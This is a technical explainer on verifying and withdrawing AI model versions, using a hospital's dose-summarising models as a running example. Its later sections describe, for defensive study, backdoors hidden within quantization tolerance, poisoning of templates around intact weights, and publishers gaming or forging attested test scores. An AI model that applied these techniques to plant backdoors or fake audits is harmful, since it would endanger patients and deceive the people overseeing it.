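With one-day statements, a fault on Friday evening would stop the summaries by Saturday evening unless someone at the publisher worked that weekend. Thirty days is comfortable for the publisher but far too long to keep using a model that confuses drug doses. Seven days is a reasonable compromise if the hospital also keeps a refusal list. The list stops M2 as soon as the hospital learns of the withdrawal, and the expiry date limits how long M2 stays in use if the hospital never does. In either case, a service that already has the key can keep it for a few more hours, until its next attestation.

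Daily renewal needs a key that a program can use without a person present, which makes the key easier to steal. A thief could keep M2 acceptable, but couldn't get new weights accepted as long as the hospital also requires the release workflow's signature on the weights.

An end date has no effect unless the verifier checks it. Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date when it verifies a boot loader, so it was unaffected when the Microsoft certificate behind ESET's 11 shims expired on 27 June 2026.

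### A list of active versions

The publisher can sign one list of every version it currently supports, instead of renewing a statement for each model. On 1 July the list changes from {*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃} to {*d*₁, *d*₃}. The hospital is still using a signer rule, because the publisher writes the list.

A list handles M1 and P1 better than a version number does, because the publisher can keep or drop any model regardless of its age. The list also needs an expiry date. Otherwise the cloud company or an intruder could supply June's list, which still has a valid signature and contains M2.

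### How CoRIM expresses the four remedies

CoRIM has a counterpart for each remedy, but the verifier applies only some of them by default.

| Remedy | Closest feature in CoRIM | What the hospital has to configure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused digests | A "replaces" link to an earlier tag | Nothing, once the new tag arrives |
| Minimum version | Security version numbers and minimums | A policy that compares them |
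| Expiring endorsements | A validity period for the manifest | A rule against manifests with no end date |
| Active versions | A Concise Tag List (CoTL) | A policy that requires such lists |

A module tag can contain a "replaces" link to an earlier tag, and the verifier must then disregard the information in the earlier tag. Birkholz and colleagues define this link for correcting erroneous information, but the publisher could also use it to remove M2's reference value. The new tag can't be empty, so it might repeat the reference value for M3. It also has to remain valid for at least as long as the manifest it corrects, because if it expired first, the verifier would discard it and M2's old reference value would apply again. The hospital should honour such a link only when the same party signed both tags. Otherwise, another trusted signer could remove the publisher's reference values.

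A withdrawn model version can be refused by setting a minimum security version number. CoRIM can compare these numbers with a minimum, but it compares ordinary version names only for equality, because names such as "3.0" often have no defined order. The publisher can also announce a minimum in an endorsement, but the verifier only records it, and the hospital's policy has to refuse models below it. Each reference value should contain both the digest and the security version number. If M2's reference value contained only the digest, the machine could report *d*₂ with the number 9, and under a literal reading of draft 12's copying rule, the verifier would attach the publisher's authority to both.

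**Validity period.** The verifier must discard an expired manifest, but a manifest doesn't need an end date. If the publisher issued M2's manifest in March without one, later manifests with short validity periods don't cancel it. The hospital should therefore refuse manifests with no end date or one too far in the future.

A Concise Tag List (CoTL) names the tags that a verifier may use. If the hospital's policy requires these lists, the verifier discards every tag that no valid list has activated. If the policy doesn't require them, every tag is active on arrival and leaving M2's tag off a list has no effect. Each model also needs its own tag, because a CoTL can only activate a whole tag.

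The verifier activates all the tags on a list or none of them. This is useful for values that belong together, such as the digests of a new loader and the new weights it was built for, since activating only some of them could approve an untested combination. But it can cause an outage. If a new list names M1, M3 and M4 and the manifest for M4 hasn't arrived, the verifier rejects the whole list, so M1 and M3 also fail when the previous list expires.

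A newer list doesn't automatically cancel an older one. Draft 12 has the verifier process every list that is valid at the time, so M2 stays active until last week's list expires. To withdraw M2 sooner, the hospital has to write its own policy that uses only the publisher's newest list. Birkholz and colleagues allow such local policies.

### When no news arrives

News of a withdrawal can easily get lost. According to an informal IETF wiki page on delivering endorsements and reference values, verifiers have no standard interface for fetching them, only various companies' own services. The hospital may therefore need separate software for each publisher, and a broken connection can go unnoticed for weeks.

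An attacker can also hide a withdrawal, either by blocking the hospital's connection to the publisher or by answering with an old signed copy of the refusal list. Old copies are fairly easy to detect, because the publisher numbers each list and the verifier records the highest number it has seen and rejects anything lower. PC firmware can use signed timestamps in the same way to reject an older set of revocations. Numbering doesn't help if the attacker blocks the connection, because the verifier can't distinguish a blocked update from a week with no withdrawals.

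The hospital then has to decide what its verifier does without fresh information. If the verifier fails open, it keeps using the last list it received. Refusal lists and minimum versions work this way unless they expire, so an attacker who blocks updates can keep M2 in use indefinitely. If the verifier fails closed, it refuses every model once its information is too old. Expiring endorsements and CoTLs work this way, so an attacker who blocks updates can stop the summaries.

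Failing closed is the better choice for patient records. Doctors can still read the records without a summary, while a summary with the wrong dose could hurt someone. Failing closed also gives the cloud company no new power, since it could always stop the service by turning off its machines. An outside attacker gains a way to interrupt the service, but if the information expires, two members of staff could approve *d*₃ by hand for 48 hours. M3 would keep working, and M2 would stay blocked because nobody had approved *d*₂.

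### Withdrawals that break working systems

A new rule that is too strict can also cause an outage. In August 2024, a Windows update raised the SBAT minimum to block vulnerable boot loaders. Microsoft's *August 13, 2024—KB5041585 (OS Builds 22621.4037 and 22631.4037)* (2024) warns that computers with both Windows and Linux might no longer start Linux after the update. Microsoft said it had applied the new minimum to these computers by mistake, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft’s August Security Updates May Prevent Linux to Boot on Dual-Boot Devices*. The error occurred even though the flaw behind the change was already two years old, as reported in It's FOSS's *Oh, no! Windows Security Update Breaks Dual-Boot Linux Systems*.

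Mistakes are hard to undo on a PC. Microsoft warns that its measures against BlackLotus can make recovery disks unusable, and that even reformatting the disk doesn't remove the measures. The hospital, by contrast, can restore an earlier policy on its verifier within minutes. It can also test a new rule against the past week's attestation records before turning it on. If a department still uses M1, testing a proposed minimum of 3 would show a series of refusals, and the hospital could add the three digests of M2 to its refusal list instead.

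## What does an approved signature leave unproved about the model?

M2 had a valid signature throughout the four months when it sometimes wrote milligrams instead of micrograms. The signature showed that the publisher's release workflow had signed exactly those files. It gave no evidence that the summaries were accurate, or that the publisher had trained M2 as it had described. A publisher could even download a stranger's model and sign it, and the model would pass every check in the hospital's rule.

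With M3, the hospital at least runs the files that the publisher signed. Many people instead run a compressed copy that somebody else made, and the publisher's signature doesn't cover that copy.

### Compressed copies of signed weights

Large models need a lot of memory, so people often quantize them, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. The quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block and a short code for each weight. If the scale is 0.02 and a weight is 0.113, the program stores the code 6, and the model later uses 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 in place of the original weight.

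The third party who quantizes M3 can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't tie the copy to the original weights. As Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest quantizer can validly sign a backdoored copy.

Somebody could establish the link by repeating the quantization and comparing digests. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported how many popular models recorded enough for this. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Two repositories had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each, usually a 4-bit version, they checked whether an outsider could find:

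- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantizing program
- the calibration file, if the quantizer used one to tell the program which weights matter most
- the environment in which someone compiled the program, such as the compiler and processor type.

None of the 198 recorded all four, partly because GGUF has no field for the environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, which are publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen cards gave the version of llama.cpp, but none named the compiler or the processor type. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148 repositories, so most lacked only a short record of the program and its environment.

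The score of 0 out of 198 doesn't rule out rebuilding these files. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories by one publisher. Using only the information on the model cards, they rebuilt one of the eight files. Two settings that the cards omitted explained most of the failures.

The model card didn't list the quantization recipe, which specifies the precision of each part of the model. A file labelled 4-bit may keep some parts at higher precision. A verifier can copy the recipe from the header of the published file.

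The other was floating-point contraction, which affects how a processor rounds *a* × *b* + *c*. Suppose it keeps two significant digits and computes 1.2 × 1.3 + 0.08. If it rounds after each step, it gets 1.6 and then 1.68, which rounds to 1.7. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.64, which rounds to 1.6. Such differences can change which scale the quantizing program picks for a block, and therefore the bytes it stores.

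| Published files | Card alone, x86 | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, Arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, 4-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | No | No | No |

With both settings, Liu and Tsai rebuilt the weights in seven of the eight files exactly on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. For the Qwen3.5 files, the default x86 build already had contraction off, so they needed only the recipe. The file that failed came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose build also depends on the exact processor of the machine that compiles it.

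If a verifier can't reproduce the exact bytes, it has to tolerate some differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that about 0.2% of the weights, or around two million in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they tested, could each move by one step without standing out from benign variation. A few well-chosen changes can be enough to alter the output. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" while staying below all their detection thresholds. A similar change might make a clinical summariser swap two units.

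Turning contraction off gave identical 4-bit files on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality, but llama.cpp did not turn it off by default as of September 2026. Liu and Tsai also want quantizers to sign a list of their inputs and settings, which independent rebuilders could check. The list must include the hash of the calibration file. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, the numbers differed slightly, which changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the quantized model.

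Even an exact rebuild wouldn't reveal that someone had prepared the weights to misbehave only after quantization. For the hospital, the simplest policy is to refuse third-party copies and ask the publisher to quantize M3. The publisher already signs each version in three formats, one of which could be quantized.

### Files around the weights

A model's output also depends on the template that wraps a user's text, on configuration files, and on code that processes the answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) show in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that someone can change what users see by republishing a model with its weights intact but its surrounding files altered. They tested this on 15 models. A signature on the weights alone stays valid after such a change, but if the publisher signs the weights and surrounding files together, the altered version fails verification.

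The OMS format can already cover every file in a model's folder, and the hospital's loader hashes the same files to compute *d*, so a swapped template would change *d*. The code that builds prompts and processes answers belongs in the boot image. Signing the bundle doesn't help if the signer put something harmful in it.

### Whether serving systems check at all

Kliukovkin found in 2026 that publishers had begun to sign models, but that enforcement when models are downloaded for serving "remains manual". This is partly because Kubernetes clusters usually check signatures at admission, when the control software decides whether a workload may start. KServe, the serving platform in the study, has four ways to deliver a model, one of them still under review. Two deliver it as a container image that the workload's description can identify by digest, so a checker could verify it at admission. The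 other two download the files after the admission check. They include plain downloads from cloud storage or a model hub, which is how most KServe users get their models.

Kliukovkin's proposed fix, which KServe had not merged, would check the signature in the component that downloads the files. In strict mode, the model doesn't start if the signature is wrong, missing or impossible to check. Strict mode has to reject missing signatures because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. A second mode reports the problem but starts the model anyway, which helps during a changeover but doesn't stop a tampered model from running.

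The study examines one platform's design and doesn't survey operators, so it doesn't show how many of them verify signatures by hand. Without an added check, such as the model-validation operator's, a signed model in an ordinary cluster is no safer than an unsigned one. The hospital is less exposed because its key service releases the records key only after its own verifier has approved the weights.

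### Models that several parties made

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that one signature is not enough when different organisations supply the data, train the base model, fine-tune it and compress it. Each may need to vouch for its own contribution.

Adapters are one example of this problem. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a base model. The common LoRA method replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, *B* and *A* together contain only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536. The adapter is therefore a small separate file, which its maker can sign independently of the base model.

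Suppose a medical software company trains an adapter with digest *a* to make M3's summaries more useful to paediatricians. The hospital might require the publisher's signature on the base model and the company's signature on the adapter. The cloud company could then combine the adapter with M1. Both signatures would be valid, although nobody had tested that combination. Spoczynski and Melara call for a cryptographic binding between the two parts, which the company could provide by signing

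σ = Sign(*sk*, (*d*₃, *a*, product, security version))

The machine would report both digests, and the verifier would compare both with the signed statement.

A policy should always require whoever made the last change to sign the complete result, because earlier signers may never have seen it. If the model uses an adapter, the hospital should also require the publisher's signature on *d*₃, which shows that the base model is genuine.

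The verifier can't make this second check if the company merges its changes into the weights, because the machine then loads one new set of weights with a new digest, and M3's original files are absent. The verifier can only read the company's signed statement that it started from *d*₃. Such a statement still helps with withdrawals. P1, the model for children's records, inherited M2's errors with units. If P1's signed record had named *d*₂ as its base, the verifier could have refused P1 as soon as the hospital added *d*₂ to its refusal list *N*. But a dishonest company could name a different base, and the verifier couldn't check the claim, as with the compressed copies in Sharif's draft.

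### Attesting how a file was made

Protected hardware can replace that word with evidence. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a system that builds software inside a confidential virtual machine:

1. The developer fixes the version of the source code and the digest of every dependency.
2. A new virtual machine starts from a public Kettle image, which the processor measures.
3. Kettle checks the inputs against their digests, runs the build and hashes the output.
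4. It records all these digests in a document and puts the document's hash, with the requester's nonce, into the free field of the hardware's report.

A verifier checks the report's signature and measurement, compares the document with the hash in the report, and compares the program with the digest in the document. If everything matches, this version of Kettle produced this output from these inputs. Nobody has to repeat the build or make it reproducible. However, if the source contains a backdoor, Kettle will still build it and record where the source came from.

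Arko and Asad define a build as any transformation of inputs into outputs, so a third party could in principle quantize M3 this way and prove that the copy came from *d*₃. But their examples are ordinary programs, and they report no measurements of the overhead.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a similar system designed for AI models, which runs fine-tuning and quantization on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. The software hashes the original model, the tokenizer, the settings, any training data and the finished model, and the hardware signs a report covering these hashes. With such a report, the maker of P1 couldn't have hidden that P1 was made from M2.

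The measurements added less than 11% to the running time of common operations, compared with the same protected machine without them, so that figure excludes any slowdown from the protected hardware itself. Large datasets can add much more time if they stay on an untrusted disk, because the software has to hash each record as it uses it. Computing one statistic over a large collection of books this way took 577 minutes instead of 332. With the data in protected memory, the difference was a few seconds.

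Kettle still requires trust in the chip maker, the firmware, the compiler and Kettle's own code. Anyone can rebuild the Kettle image from its public source to check that its measurement is as expected. A hostile build script is harder to rule out, because it runs in the same virtual machine as the software that records the build. Arko and Asad plan to put a sandbox between the two but have not yet built it.

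### Attesting a test result

Knowing how the publisher made M3 doesn't tell the hospital whether M3 gets drug doses right. For that, someone has to test it, and the publisher may not want to hand over the weights. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running the test in protected hardware. For M3, this would work as follows:

1. The publisher loads M3 into an auditing program whose code is public.
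2. The program hashes the weights, gets *d*₃ and runs the test.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains a hash of *d*₃, the test's configuration and the score.
4. The hospital's verifier checks the report and the measurement of the auditing program. It also checks that the digest in the certificate equals the *d* that the AI service reports.

The hospital could then accept any weights with a high enough certified score. Once M4 had a certificate, it would pass without a policy edit. A test with enough doses in micrograms would probably have kept M2 out, though like any test it could miss a hidden backdoor.

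Imamura's prototype, which scans a Python script for security flaws on Intel SGX, shows only that the hardware can certify a result. Imamura gives no timings. In *Attestable Audits*, a separate project despite the name, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three benchmarks on a language model, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B, inside AWS Nitro Enclaves.

| Where the model ran | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
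| --- | --- | --- |
| Processor, in an enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 |

Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as a processor and 21.7 times as much as a GPU. By their own prices, however, the 21.7 compares the unprotected processor with the GPU, and the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor, and they expect a version on protected GPUs to cost about five times as much as normal. At the measured rate, writing 5,000 summaries of 200 tokens each would cost $58 but take one machine about six days.

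The publisher can also choose which results to show. If a faulty model passes a randomly drawn test 20% of the time, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten attempts. Imamura therefore recommends that policies specify the exact test configuration they require. But the publisher could train the next model on a fixed public test. The design by Schnabl and colleagues can keep the test data secret from the publisher and the weights secret from the tester, so the hospital could supply its own cases.

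Who hosts the auditing machine also matters. According to Imamura, researchers have extracted the keys that sign attestation reports by attaching equipment worth less than $1,000 to a machine's memory. A publisher that hosted its own audit could use such a key to forge a perfect score. Imamura suggests a neutral host and names cloud companies as natural candidates. The hospital should choose a host other than the company that serves its model, because that company might gain from certifying a cheaper model. If the chip maker later revokes the firmware version behind a certificate, the certificate fails verification and the publisher must rerun the test.
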